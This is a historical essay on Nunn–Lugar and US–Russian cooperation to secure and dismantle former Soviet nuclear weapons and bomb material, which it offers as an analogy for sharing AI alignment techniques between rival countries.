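# Nunn–Lugar and US–Russian laboratory cooperation on nuclear security, and what they teach about sharing AI alignment techniques

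## The nuclear danger left by the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, some 30,000 nuclear weapons lay in the newly independent states of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, 2022). Over the next two decades the United States paid to guard, move and dismantle much of this arsenal, and American weapons scientists worked inside the Russian laboratories that had designed it. The main American programme was Cooperative Threat Reduction, better known as Nunn–Lugar after the two senators behind the 1991 Act that created it.

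The United States was helping a former enemy, which might become an enemy again, control a dangerous technology because Americans would also suffer if control failed. By the same reasoning, a country ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) might benefit from giving a rival its alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system do what its developers intend or for testing whether it does.

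By the mid-1990s American officials worried less about a deliberate Russian attack than about nuclear leakage. In *DCI Testimony 3/20/96*, CIA director Deutch (1996) told senators that the threat of a strike with hundreds or thousands of weapons had much diminished, but that there was a new threat of hostile states or terrorists acquiring nuclear material or even a finished weapon.

### Why the material matters most

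A nuclear explosion needs a material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction, which in practice means uranium or plutonium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share for a weapon. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, uses the usual definition of highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with more than 20 percent U-235. Weapons designers prefer about 90 percent, while most power reactors run on less than 5. Plutonium is made in reactors and comes out mixed into spent fuel so radioactive that it is dangerous to handle, and a chemical plant has to separate it.

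Both routes take years and large, expensive factories. A thief who steals HEU or separated plutonium avoids them, because the material needs no further enrichment or irradiation. Both materials give off so little radiation that one or two people can carry a container of either by hand. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that one explosive requires 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The US Department of Energy told the auditors that less might be enough, and Deutch mentioned a figure as low as four kilograms.

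Lack of know-how had once been a barrier too, but Deutch thought knowledge of weapon design had spread so widely that secrecy no longer gave adequate protection, and that the main obstacle was now getting the material. A panel of President Clinton's science advisers, chaired by the physicist John Holdren, wrote in a secret report, now partly declassified at the Clinton Library (1995), that stolen material might cut the time a country needed to build a bomb from a decade to months, or to days if it had prepared everything else.

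Whether terrorists could do the same is more contested. In *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles*, Bunn (2006) cites repeated government studies that found a technically capable group could plausibly make a crude bomb. He also quotes the security chief of Russia's atomic ministry, who in 2002 called this "absolutely impossible". Bunn thinks the official was wrong, but no group has ever tested this. There is stronger reason to worry about a state that already employs engineers and lacks only the fissile material.

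Holdren's panel put the former Soviet stock at about 1,000 tons of highly enriched uranium and 170 tons of plutonium. About half was in weapons, which the defence ministry guarded well. The other half was spread over some 100 sites belonging to other bodies, and was enough for roughly 30,000 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's figures for the material needed per bomb. These totals were estimates. GAO's auditors used higher figures for Soviet production, and an Energy Department official told them there might be 35 sites that nobody had yet identified.

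### A system built to stop spies

In this report, "material security" means guarding, locking up and counting such material, which officials call "material protection, control and accounting". Protection covers fences, sensors, armed guards, background checks and exit monitors that detect uranium or plutonium on anyone leaving. Control covers vaults, tamper-evident seals and rules against working alone. For accounting, a facility starts with its last inventory, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what it can weigh and count. An unexplained gap may mean theft. In the mid-1990s, American plants could update these accounts within 24 hours, and some could do so within four.

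Soviet nuclear security had relied on controlling people. The Soviet Union put its weapons complex in fenced, closed cities, gave nuclear workers the best of what its economy produced, and had the KGB watch them. Two staff members and at least one security officer were supposed to be present whenever anyone handled nuclear material. Planners worried mainly about Western spies getting in. They worried little about employees stealing uranium, because an employee could not leave the country or meet a foreigner unobserved, and so had nowhere to take it.

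Russian officials told GAO's auditors that the Soviet security system had generally worked, and Bunn calls it sensible for the society it served. The lack of surviving reports of major thefts from Soviet times is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plants' accounts could hardly have revealed one. Plants kept these accounts to show that they had met production quotas, and many defined any difference between input and output as "lost to waste", so no material was ever recorded as missing. Managers who beat their quota had a reason to hide the surplus in case of a bad year, and Holdren's panel thought that some of these secret stocks might amount to tons. Research institutes ordered more HEU than they needed and forgot the remainder. After independence, officials in Kazakhstan found enough HEU from a cancelled naval reactor project for more than two dozen weapons.

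After 1991 the borders opened and the KGB's successors were weak. Wages at nuclear sites came months late or not at all. The human layer of the system had gone, and underneath it there was little equipment to fall back on. Bunn describes the state of the sites:

- Most buildings with bomb material had no sensor to sound an alarm if someone walked out with it.
- Many seals were wax or clay with a stamp, so any worker who held the stamp could open a container and reseal it.
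- Material often sat in lockers whose padlocks a bolt-cutter would snap in seconds.
- Thousands of containers existed on paper, and in many cases nobody had looked inside for decades.

GAO auditors saw weak accounting and security at two Russian institutes in March 1995. At the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, staff were still counting between 70,000 and 80,000 small discs of uranium and plutonium and did not know the exact number. Each disc was easy to pocket. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the auditors walked up to a building holding several hundred kilograms of bomb-usable material without showing identification, and found one unarmed guard inside. Holdren's panel heard of another site where a fence around the guardhouse was there to stop the guards from stealing bread from the bakery next door.

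The United States had only recently adopted the standard by which it judged Soviet nuclear accounting. Energy Department officials conceded that Soviet methods resembled those the United States had used in the early days of its own nuclear programme.

### The thefts of 1992–94

The earliest known thief was Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Between May and September 1992, according to Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, he took 50 to 70 grams of uranium at a time while his colleagues were out smoking. After some 20 to 25 thefts, he had 1.5 kilograms of 90 percent HEU. The plant never noticed, as laboratory rules allowed for a certain "irretrievable loss", which hid the thefts, and the doors had no detectors. Police arrested him at Podolsk railway station that October during an unrelated investigation, according to the survey of confirmed cases in *Illicit Nuclear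 Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002).

Two thefts from the Russian Northern Fleet followed in 1993. In July a guard and a sailor took fuel rods containing 1.8 kilograms of 36 percent HEU from a naval base. Security officers recovered the rods, and the two men went to prison. The Arms Control Association's *Dismantling Russia's Nuclear Subs* describes as troubling the claims that they had acted on the orders of more senior officers. In November a naval officer stole 4.5 kilograms of 20 percent HEU from the Sevmorput shipyard in Murmansk. His brother worked there and had told him how poorly guarded the fuel was, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*. According to the panel's account in the Clinton Library papers, the thief came through a hole in the fence, sawed off a padlock, levered the door open with a pole he found there, broke up several fuel elements,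 and left the way he had come. The military prosecutor remarked that "potatoes were guarded better". The yard discovered the break-in within hours, but police caught him only six months later, when he went looking for a buyer.

In 1994 stolen nuclear material turned up abroad. On 10 August German police at Munich airport seized mixed uranium and plutonium fuel containing 363 grams of plutonium from a flight out of Moscow. In the sting that led to the seizure, undercover German agents had offered $260 million for four kilograms, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low Grade Nuclear Thefts Up*. The seizure therefore proved that plutonium could get out of Russia, but it isn't evidence of a real buyer. In December an anonymous tip led Czech police to a parked car in Prague holding 2.7 kilograms of HEU enriched to 87.7 percent. Potter and Sokova think both lots probably came from Obninsk.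 They are more doubtful about another case that appears on most lists, the reported seizure of three kilograms of HEU in St Petersburg in March 1994. No one has found a record of any prosecution, and some Russian analysts suspect that officials invented or altered the story.

The material from these cases was not enough for a bomb, even combined. The HEU from Podolsk, the two naval thefts and Prague totaled about 10.5 kilograms, less than half of the international agency's figure for one weapon, and most of it was far below weapons grade. The Munich plutonium was under 5 percent of what a weapon would need. In most of the cases Potter and Sokova examined, the thief was an employee who acted alone, had money problems and was inept at selling the material, and the buyer was a policeman or an intelligence agent. Deutch had no evidence that any terrorist group had obtained fissile material.

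This record offers little reassurance because it includes only the thieves who were caught. GAO's auditors noted that thefts had been discovered by chance and not through controls at plants or borders, which is slightly too strong for Murmansk but accurate for Luch. A competent thief who already had a buyer would not appear in the record. Russian officials did not give a consistent count either. Over the years, their public figures ranged from no thefts of weapons-usable material to 52 cases of nuclear theft.

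Minatom, the Russian atomic energy ministry, insisted in the mid-1990s that all its nuclear material was accounted for. Its minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said the West was stirring up fears of smuggling to take control of Russia's nuclear industry. Holdren's panel thought the denials had a budgetary motive, because admitting a problem would have forced Minatom to divert money from projects it preferred. Russia's own counterintelligence service and interior ministry had begun to contradict Minatom inside the government, so it is hard to dismiss the alarm as an American invention.

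Bunn writes that in late 1994 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which pools the nuclear judgements of the US intelligence agencies, concluded that no nuclear facility in the former Soviet Union had adequate safeguards and security. When Deutch described the finding publicly, he limited it to sites with weapons-usable material outside the Russian defence ministry and measured them "by international standards". His narrower version is safer to rely on, because he thought the ministry's warheads were better protected and rated the chance of losing one as slight.

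### Four dangers, several departments

The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (1994) recorded fears that materials, technology, expertise or actual weapons would spread, and each called for a different remedy.

Warheads stranded in the new states caused the most alarm at first. The Soviet military brought its short-range weapons back to Russia by May 1992 with no apparent losses, but long-range ones stayed in Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. On paper, Ukraine became the world's third-largest nuclear power, although it did not fully control the weapons on its soil. But Brent Scowcroft, the first President Bush's national security adviser, later recalled hoping that several states would divide the Soviet arsenal, since any single attack would then be smaller.

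Experts who emigrated posed a slower danger. Deutch said that potentially thousands of disaffected people in Russia's nuclear complex knew about nuclear materials and had access to them. If design knowledge was already widespread, a weapons expert who left without any material would have added little to a crude bomb project. He would have been more useful to a government trying to produce its own plutonium or HEU, as Deutch believed Iran was.

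Another danger was unauthorized or accidental use, for example by a rogue officer or in a mishap during transport. One technical defence is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon but does not stop anyone from carrying it away. A Russian whom Deutch described as knowledgeable thought that an officer with access could swap a warhead for a training dummy and go unnoticed for six months. Deutch had no corroboration for this, but he found it unnerving.

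No single US department ran all of this work, and the divisions caused friction. In the early years the Energy Department ran material security in Russia partly with Defense Department money, which Holdren's panel called a recipe for conflict between agencies. President Clinton moved the whole programme to Energy in fiscal year 1996. The table shows the main programmes, with dates from GAO and the timeline in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

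| Danger | Main US programmes | Lead department |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads stranded in new states | Nunn–Lugar help with removing warheads and destroying missiles (Act of 1991) | Defense |
| Stolen material | Material security, through government-to-government agreements (from 1993) and lab-to-lab contracts (from 1994) | Energy, at first partly with Defense funds |
| Emigrating experts | International Science and Technology Center (announced 1992) | State |
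| Emigrating experts | Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (1993); Nuclear Cities Initiative (1998) | Energy |
| Unauthorized or accidental use | Nunn–Lugar security for warheads in transport and storage | Defense |
| Unauthorized or accidental use | Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (signed 1994) | Energy |

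## How Congress came to fund a former enemy in 1991

Nunn–Lugar, the oldest of these programmes, nearly failed before it began. On 13 November 1991 its main sponsor withdrew a plan for $1 billion of aid to the Soviet Union because he could not get it through Congress. Twelve days later the Senate approved a narrower plan by 86 votes to 8. The Soviet arsenal had hardly become more dangerous in those twelve days, so events in Washington explain most of the change.

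### From the coup to the first plan

In August 1991 hardliners kept the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, under house arrest for three days before their coup collapsed. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met him in Moscow on 2 September. According to the Soviet record of their talk, the National Security Archive's *Conversation with the U.S. Senator S. Nunn* (1991), Nunn asked whether control of the nuclear weapons had held during the coup. "Absolutely," Gorbachev answered. He said he had looked into it again and thought the system quite reliable, though he would probably take additional measures. Nunn nevertheless flew home convinced that the Soviet empire was finished and that both countries had a huge security problem.

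Most of the conversation was about other things. Gorbachev wanted the West to stop encouraging the break-up of the Union. He also hoped that Americans would buy Soviet rocket engines in a deal he valued at $5 billion to $10 billion. Nunn offered exchanges of military officers and help converting arms factories to civilian production. He also suggested fitting missiles with a device to destroy them after an accidental or unauthorized launch. Neither man mentioned American money for dismantling warheads.

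That request came in the autumn, after Gorbachev had pledged to destroy whole classes of short-range weapons, including all Soviet nuclear artillery shells and mines. Soviet officials told Americans that they wanted American help to destroy nearly 15,000 nuclear weapons. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Senator Joseph Biden told colleagues that a senior aide to Gorbachev had estimated that dismantling the arsenal would take 40 years with existing Soviet capacity.

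Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had meanwhile proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on humanitarian aid for the Soviet population. He and Nunn merged their ideas into a package of food and medicine for the winter, help in dismantling weapons, and retraining for soldiers and arms workers. In early November they inserted it into the $291 billion defence authorization bill while a conference committee was reconciling the House and Senate versions.

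This was a poor way to introduce a controversial idea, because members of Congress can't amend a bill once it leaves such a committee. They had to either accept aid to Moscow or reject the whole defence bill. The timing was also bad, because on 5 November the Democrat Harris Wofford had won an upset in Pennsylvania's Senate election by stressing needs at home. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*, conservative Republicans started the revolt, but Democratic leaders were accusing President Bush of neglecting Americans. Nunn said that colleagues in both parties privately agreed with him but told him their constituents would not stand for the aid.

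Bush could have given them political cover but did not. He and his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had objected from the start to taking such aid out of the defence budget while Soviet needs were still unclear. When Nunn and Aspin pleaded for a statement of support, the administration repeated that it had "no objection" to giving the President the power to spend the money. The Republican leader in the Senate, Bob Dole, later said that Bush was feeling sensitive after so much criticism for helping people overseas. On 13 November Nunn withdrew the package. He planned to try again early in 1992, but feared that an election year would be worse.

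### Twelve days in November

By 25 November voters were no keener on foreign aid, and the White House had still not endorsed the idea. The sponsors had changed what they could, starting with how they described the problem.

Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became secretary of defense, and his colleagues had just finished a study called *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. Carter belonged to a network of scholars and politicians that the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had been building since the early 1980s, as did Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican with a long interest in foreign policy. Carter briefed the two senators on 19 November. Two days later they hosted a breakfast for 16 senators, where he presented the findings again.

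The study identified three dangers: nuclear weapons might be divided among new governments in an unsafe or destabilizing way; someone might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon or its parts; and weakening control might let weapons or components leave Soviet territory. Nunn read these conclusions to the Senate, and the sponsors put them into the Act's findings almost word for word, adding that weapons know-how might leave too. Carter's underlying idea was that the people who control nuclear weapons depend on the society around them. In a 2016 speech reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Carter*, he recalled that few analysts had appreciated this. They had studied accidental war and first strikes but had given little thought to what happens to an arsenal's custodians when their state collapses.

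The sponsors also removed the retraining of soldiers and workers from the proposal and left food and medicine to a separate amendment. They halved the funding to $500 million and gave the President discretion over all of it. Lugar's partnership made the plan visibly bipartisan, whereas the Nunn–Aspin version had two Democratic sponsors.

Soviet visitors helped to persuade the doubters. Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, a Republican, said that a delegation led by the deputy minister of atomic energy had made a very compelling case for technical and financial help. David Boren, a leading member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that American intelligence and Soviet guests had warned that food shortages could bring down the Soviet government that winter. The guests, who included Yevgeny Primakov, the new head of Soviet foreign intelligence, had an interest in American help, but Boren was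 hearing similar warnings from the American ambassador and his predecessor.

Senators then addressed who might be blamed for the spending. Dole backed the amendment, but said it would be unfair for Democrats to attack Bush for spending the money after voting to make it available. Al Gore, a Democrat, agreed that the President should not have to fear partisan criticism over it. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, told his constituents in West Virginia that he had mostly voted against foreign aid for years and did not regard this as foreign aid.

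Nunn and Lugar attached the resulting Act to a bill implementing the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear arms. The bill was originally meant to let the United States give surplus equipment to its NATO allies instead of destroying it. Some accounts wrongly place the Act in the defence authorization bill, from which Nunn had withdrawn his first version.

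All eight senators who voted no were Republicans, and six senators did not vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reports that the White House supported the new version, but on the Senate floor neither Nunn nor Dole could confirm that. Nunn knew only that officials did not oppose it, and he expected a lopsided vote to win their support. Negotiations with the House cut the Senate's $500 million for weapons to $400 million and its $200 million for an airlift of food and medicine to $100 million. Bush signed the bill on 12 December.

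### The case for paying, and the case against

*The Nunn-Lugar Initiative*, by Senators Nunn and Lugar, describes their policy as dealing with the Soviet military threat at its source. Supporters came to call it "defense by other means". The argument depends on four premises: that Soviet disorder now threatened Americans more than a Soviet attack did, that its consequences would reach the United States, that help was cheap, and that Moscow wanted it.

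The evidence of disorder was real but mostly indirect. Biden cited a Soviet defence ministry warning, issued five days before the debate, that people were stealing equipment from army units. Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, repeated a Soviet scholar's story that rebels in Azerbaijan had briefly broken into a site holding nuclear weapons. Nobody had evidence of a missing warhead. Three days after Bush signed the Act, Cheney said on television that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their roughly 25,000 to 30,000 weapons, as many as 250 could end up outside their control.

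Cheney was working out what a one percent failure would mean and did not say that he expected one, so *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) goes too far in treating his remark as a prediction. It also gives Nunn–Lugar too much credit for the failure not happening. The short-range weapons were already back in Russia before Washington and Moscow signed the umbrella agreement, which set the general terms for the aid, and Soviet officers had moved them largely without American money. The premise still holds, since a danger can be worth insuring against even if it never materializes, but the absence of stolen warheads in 1992 is poor evidence that the aid worked.

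Hardly anyone disputed that Americans would suffer if control of the Soviet arsenal failed. Boren said that at least 12,000 Soviet warheads could hit the United States, and Lugar warned of a nuclear "fire sale" to the highest bidder. Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican and the amendment's most persistent critic in the debate, accepted that reducing these dangers was in the American interest but doubted that the money would achieve this.

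The sponsors could easily show that the cost was small. Their $500 million was about one-sixth of one percent of the defence budget, and an eighth of the $4 billion that Congress was giving to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme to shoot down missiles in flight. Nunn called his amendment the same thing "up close", because it would destroy weapons with a hammer instead of an interceptor. But comparing the sum with the defence budget shows only that the United States could afford it. Wallop pointed out that the Soviets had already promised to destroy these weapons, and he asked why they shouldn't pay the Americans for helping. Lugar granted that the Soviets might destroy them on their own over the years, but American money would make it happen sooner.

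I think this exchange matters most, though neither man put a value on the time saved. If dismantlement would have taken 40 years, most of the weapons would have spent decades in a country that might break apart, and speeding up the work was worth far more than $500 million. Soviet officials had told Claiborne Pell, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, that they could not finish before the end of the century. Even on that less alarming estimate, thousands of warheads would have remained through the most unstable years.

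Russian officials disagreed about whether they wanted the help. Biden said that officials were "literally begging" for it, which was a fair description of the atomic energy ministry's delegation. The intelligence service was warier. In November 1991 Primakov had described the emergency to senators in Washington. By March 1992 he was working for the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and wrote to him that the Americans intended to make a full inventory of Russian nuclear weapons to bring them under US control. He suggested approaching the Europeans instead, but he also thought mutually beneficial agreements with the Americans were possible, especially on the environmental damage that destroying weapons might cause. Blanton and Savranskaya published a summary of the letter.

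Wallop also objected that American aid might free Soviet funds for new weapons, and that Moscow did not keep its promises. A presidential report of February 1991 had found the Soviet Union in violation of the treaty limiting missile defences and the convention banning biological weapons. Nunn accepted that the Soviets were still modernizing their nuclear forces, but he expected a large cutback by spring because the republics were cutting off the money.

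Biden replied that if a criminal has a gun to your head and does not know how to unload it, you show him how, even if he has broken his word about the dynamite in his garage. The analogy works well against the complaint about broken treaties, because past cheating does not make a loaded gun any safer. It is weaker against the fungibility objection, that money saved on dismantling old weapons could be spent on new ones. Biden allowed that the criminal might come back with another gun, but judged that unloading this one was worth it. That judgement is reasonable when the weapons destroyed are numerous and badly guarded, but it depends on how much new weaponry the savings could buy, and neither side offered a figure.

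Opponents of foreign aid argued that Americans should come first. Nunn replied that the money would come from the Defense Department, not from domestic programmes. He was right for 1992, because budget law capped defence and domestic spending separately, so cancelling the aid would not have freed money for domestic programmes. He also predicted that a smaller Soviet threat would later release defence money for needs at home.

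### The terms and their price

The final text, in the U.S. Congress' *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), let the President transfer up to $400 million of the money Congress had already given the Pentagon for fiscal year 1992. He could take it from operations and maintenance or from working capital, but not from activities, such as training, that the defence secretary considered essential to military readiness. He also needed authority in a separate appropriations measure, and had to give Congress 15 days' notice of which account would lose the money and what it would pay for.

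This arrangement helped the sponsors win votes because they could say they were not adding to the budget. But it also made every project compete with things the Pentagon already wanted to do, under a defence secretary who had been reluctant to pay. The authority also covered only one fiscal year. The U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on the FY93 National Defense Authorization Act* (1992) records a House proposal to extend it through fiscal 1993 so that the Pentagon could still spend what remained.

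Another clause directed the programme to use American technology and technicians "to the extent feasible". This "buy American" rule gave domestic firms a stake, and Lugar also used it to answer the fungibility objection, arguing that if the President hired American contractors, the cash need not pass through Soviet hands. But money paid to American contractors could not also pay Soviet engineers, and Nunn had told the Senate that giving Soviet weapons experts constructive work was among the amendment's most important purposes. With retraining already removed from the bill, the rule worked against that purpose.

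Congress also allowed the President to make aid conditional on the recipient reimbursing the United States in oil, strategic materials or industrial goods. This went some way towards Wallop's idea that the Soviets should be the ones paying, but the President did not have to require repayment.

The conditions took more bargaining. Before any aid could flow, the President had to certify that the recipient was "committed to":

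- investing substantial resources of its own in dismantling or destroying the weapons;
- forgoing military modernization beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed;
- keeping material and components from destroyed warheads out of new ones;
- helping the United States to verify the destruction;
- complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
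- observing internationally recognized human rights, including the protection of minorities.

These conditions made it easier for conservatives to support the bill. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on Pell's Foreign Relations Committee, became a cosponsor, although he missed the vote. Nunn credited him with the condition on verification.

The words "committed to" kept the conditions from blocking the programme. No president could have certified in 1991 that Moscow was complying with all its arms control agreements, because his own government had just reported that it was not, but he could certify that a new government intended to comply. When Wallop asked how serious the sponsors were about compliance, Nunn pointed to the words "committed to" and said that the President would have to judge.

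Wallop called the conditions words of convenience, and he had a point. When he asked what counted as a "substantial" investment in dismantling weapons, Lugar left it to the President, and Nunn talked instead about how far weapons production should fall. Wallop warned that such vague wording would invite political attack from both left and right, and later disputes over certification bore him out. He also complained that the draft's clause on modernization could be read as letting American taxpayers fund replacement weapons, and Nunn rewrote it on the spot to rule out replacement plainly. Biden wanted no conditions at all, because destroying Soviet warheads served Americans however Moscow behaved on human rights or treaties.

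Lugar argued that Americans who took part in the destruction would see more on the ground than arms inspectors ever had, and would know whether old warheads were going into new weapons. But the same access gave a Russian intelligence officer reason to be suspicious. An American who counts the warheads being destroyed may also learn something about those that remain, which is close to what Primakov feared.

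Dismantling a warhead leaves its uranium and plutonium behind, and the Act required only that the recipient be committed to keeping them out of new weapons. Cranston and Pell offered an amendment under which the United States would trade food for Soviet bomb material, and the uranium would be diluted until it was useless for weapons. Biden praised the idea but asked for time to study it in committee, and Cranston withdrew it the same day.

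In fiscal year 1994, Congress gave the program its own budget line instead of borrowing from other Pentagon accounts. According to the U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on FY94 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1993), both chambers provided the $400 million the administration had requested for threat reduction in the former Soviet Union and reserved $60 million for joint ventures between American and Russian companies. Les Aspin, whose own plan to spend Pentagon money on the Soviet Union had failed two years earlier, was by then defence secretary.

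## Dismantling missiles, moving warheads and buying uranium

The programme was slow even with funding, because Washington wanted an umbrella agreement with each government, then a further agreement for each type of project, then contracts, most of which went to American firms. Bunn points out that helping Moscow was also a strange job for arms-control officials trained to drive hard bargains with it. But the promise of aid began to influence Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus before much equipment arrived, because they had to decide what to do with the Soviet warheads on their soil.

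### What the three republics received

Ukraine demanded the most for returning its warheads. It wanted compensation for their uranium, which Russia would be able to sell. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), a State Department official's account, describes the solution. The United States advanced $160 million to Russia, which used it to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and later repaid the advance in diluted bomb uranium. In exchange, Ukraine agreed to send Russia 1,900 long-range warheads and to join the Nonproliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

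The United States had leverage over Russia too. It was about to buy billions of dollars' worth of Russian bomb uranium, and it would not let its company sign the contract until the American, Russian and Ukrainian governments had agreed on what to do with Ukraine's warheads. The three presidents signed a Trilateral Statement on the warheads on 14 January 1994, and the companies signed the uranium contract the same day.

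Ukraine also received a security assurance and help with dismantling its missiles. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect the borders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Russia broke that promise when it annexed Crimea in 2014. Other governments could deliver the fuel and the dismantling help within a few years, and did, but the assurance depended on Russia choosing to honor it in every later year.

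Kazakhstan and Belarus bargained less hard than Ukraine. The Trilateral Statement promised them compensation for their uranium as well. The United States also helped Kazakhstan seal the tunnels of the Soviet nuclear test site and eliminate its remaining missile forces, according to *With Courage and Persistence*, the Pentagon's official history of the programme (Harahan 2014). Belarus had only 81 long-range warheads, so it had less to trade. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine at the end of May 1996 and Belarus that November. Bunn considers the promises of Nunn–Lugar aid crucial in all three cases. But Washington and Moscow were also applying pressure together, and nobody can say how much the aid would have achieved without that pressure.

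### Emptying the silos at Pervomaysk

Pervomaysk, in southern Ukraine, was the base of a missile division in the 43rd Rocket Army, which had once been the largest in the Soviet rocket forces. The army had 130 SS-19 intercontinental missiles in underground silos. Harahan describes how its crews removed each one in eight days:

- On day one, technicians detached the warhead inside the silo, and a guarded convoy took it to the division's depot.
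- On day two, they drained the missile's fuel, a toxic liquid that Russians call heptyl.
- On days three and four, they drained amyl, the oxidizer that heptyl needs to burn.
- On days five and six, specialists worked inside the silo, taking out sensitive equipment.
- On day seven, cranes lifted the missile onto a transporter.
- On day eight, the crew removed the last of the fuel and drove the missile to the main base.

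Ukrainian officers did this work, at first with their own trucks and cranes. The US defense secretary, William Perry, visited in March 1994 and promised storage tanks for the fuel and a plant to clean and shred the missiles. When he returned a year later, the army had emptied half of its SS-19 regiments and shipped more than half of its warheads to Russia, but most of the American equipment had still not arrived. The equipment that had reached Ukraine's ports sat on the docks for weeks or months because customs officers and tax collectors would not release it.

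American help mattered more in the next stage, the destruction of the silos. In September 1995 the engineering company Bechtel won a $25 million contract to manage it. Russia still had SS-19s in service, so Ukraine's parliament insisted on keeping the missile's secrets, and Ukrainian subcontractors did all the sensitive work. The army's commander, General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, wanted them to hire only former rocket officers, because fuel residue in the silos made the work dangerous for beginners. American procurement law required open bidding, which no one in Ukraine practised, so Bechtel's manager asked for a list of licensed firms that could bid against each other. Mikhtyuk correctly predicted that whoever won would hire his officers anyway.

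In January 1996 the defence ministers of the United States, Russia and Ukraine turned a key together to blow up the first silo. They returned in June to plant sunflowers where its lid had been. At a typical site, workers removed the steel door, blasted the shaft to a depth of eight metres and left the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could confirm the result, then filled it with rubble.

Crews destroyed 60 silos that year, which few people had thought possible. Ukraine's government had helped by clearing up the problems with taxes, customs and site access. Some Ukrainians had feared that American aid would stop once the last warhead was gone, but the work continued, and the last SS-19 came out of its silo in June 1998.

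The warheads had already left Ukraine when the silos were blown up. Destroying the silos made the decision to give up the weapons much harder to reverse, and all three governments could check the destruction from space.

### Warheads by rail and uranium by air

The warheads travelled by rail in military custody. Nunn–Lugar's early deliveries included Kevlar blankets to shield warheads from bullets and fragments, and kits to make Russian railcars safer and harder to break into. The equipment was modest and revealed little about the weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, Russian generals asked for more help to move hundreds of warheads from missile bases and naval ports to central storage sites.

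The United States dealt with Kazakhstan's forgotten naval reactor fuel differently, by taking it out of the country. In the autumn of 1994, an American team packed about 600 kilograms of HEU into containers at the Ulba plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. The US Air Force flew it to Delaware, and it then went by road to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. This operation, Project Sapphire, permanently ended the need to guard the uranium at Ulba. It was possible because Kazakhstan had no weapons programme of its own and was willing to give the uranium up.

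Russia had to dilute its bomb uranium before letting it leave the country. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, former officials of the Russian atomic energy and foreign ministries, explains that this was because the uranium's exact mix of isotopes was classified.

### Bomb uranium as reactor fuel

Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in October 1991 that the United States buy uranium from Soviet weapons for use as reactor fuel. He published the idea in The New York Times and pitched it to Viktor Mikhailov, the future head of Minatom, in a hallway at a Washington workshop, according to Columbia University's *Steve Fetter Oral History*. The United States and Russia signed the highly enriched uranium purchase agreement, which became known as "Megatons to Megawatts", in February 1993. Russia would dilute 500 tons of weapons uranium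 over 20 years, and the United States would buy the product as fuel for power stations.

Russian plants milled the metal from weapon components into chips, burned these to an oxide, purified it and turned it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. They then mixed this gas in a pipe with a blendstock, the same gas with much less U-235. They made the blendstock from depleted uranium left over from decades of enrichment, which they enriched again to 1.5 percent U-235. Mixing in natural uranium instead would have produced fuel that failed reactor standards, because the bomb uranium contained too much U-234, which is highly radioactive, and U-236, which absorbs the neutrons a reactor needs. In a full year the plants mixed 30 tons of HEU at about 90 percent with 885 tons of blendstock, which gave 915 tons of fuel at about 4.4 percent.

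Buyers of reactor fuel normally pay separately for the natural uranium and for its enrichment, which the industry measures in separative work units. A full year's fuel contained about 5.5 million units, so at the opening price of $82.10 per unit, the enrichment alone would have earned Russia some $450 million a year, more than Congress was giving the entire Nunn–Lugar programme. But making the blendstock used about 4 million units. Timbie concludes that dilution is an inefficient way to produce fuel and makes sense only for getting rid of bomb uranium. The inefficiency did benefit Russia, because it kept the enrichment plants busy and their staff employed.

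The United States had to be sure that it was getting diluted bomb uranium, since buying freshly made fuel would have done nothing for security. American experts watched each stage of the process at four Russian plants, and World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* reports some 94 visits to one of them. At two plants, detectors on the outside of the pipes continuously measured the enrichment and flow of the uranium gas. Russians had similar rights to inspect the American plants that received the fuel. Both sides could check what they needed to without seeing a warhead.

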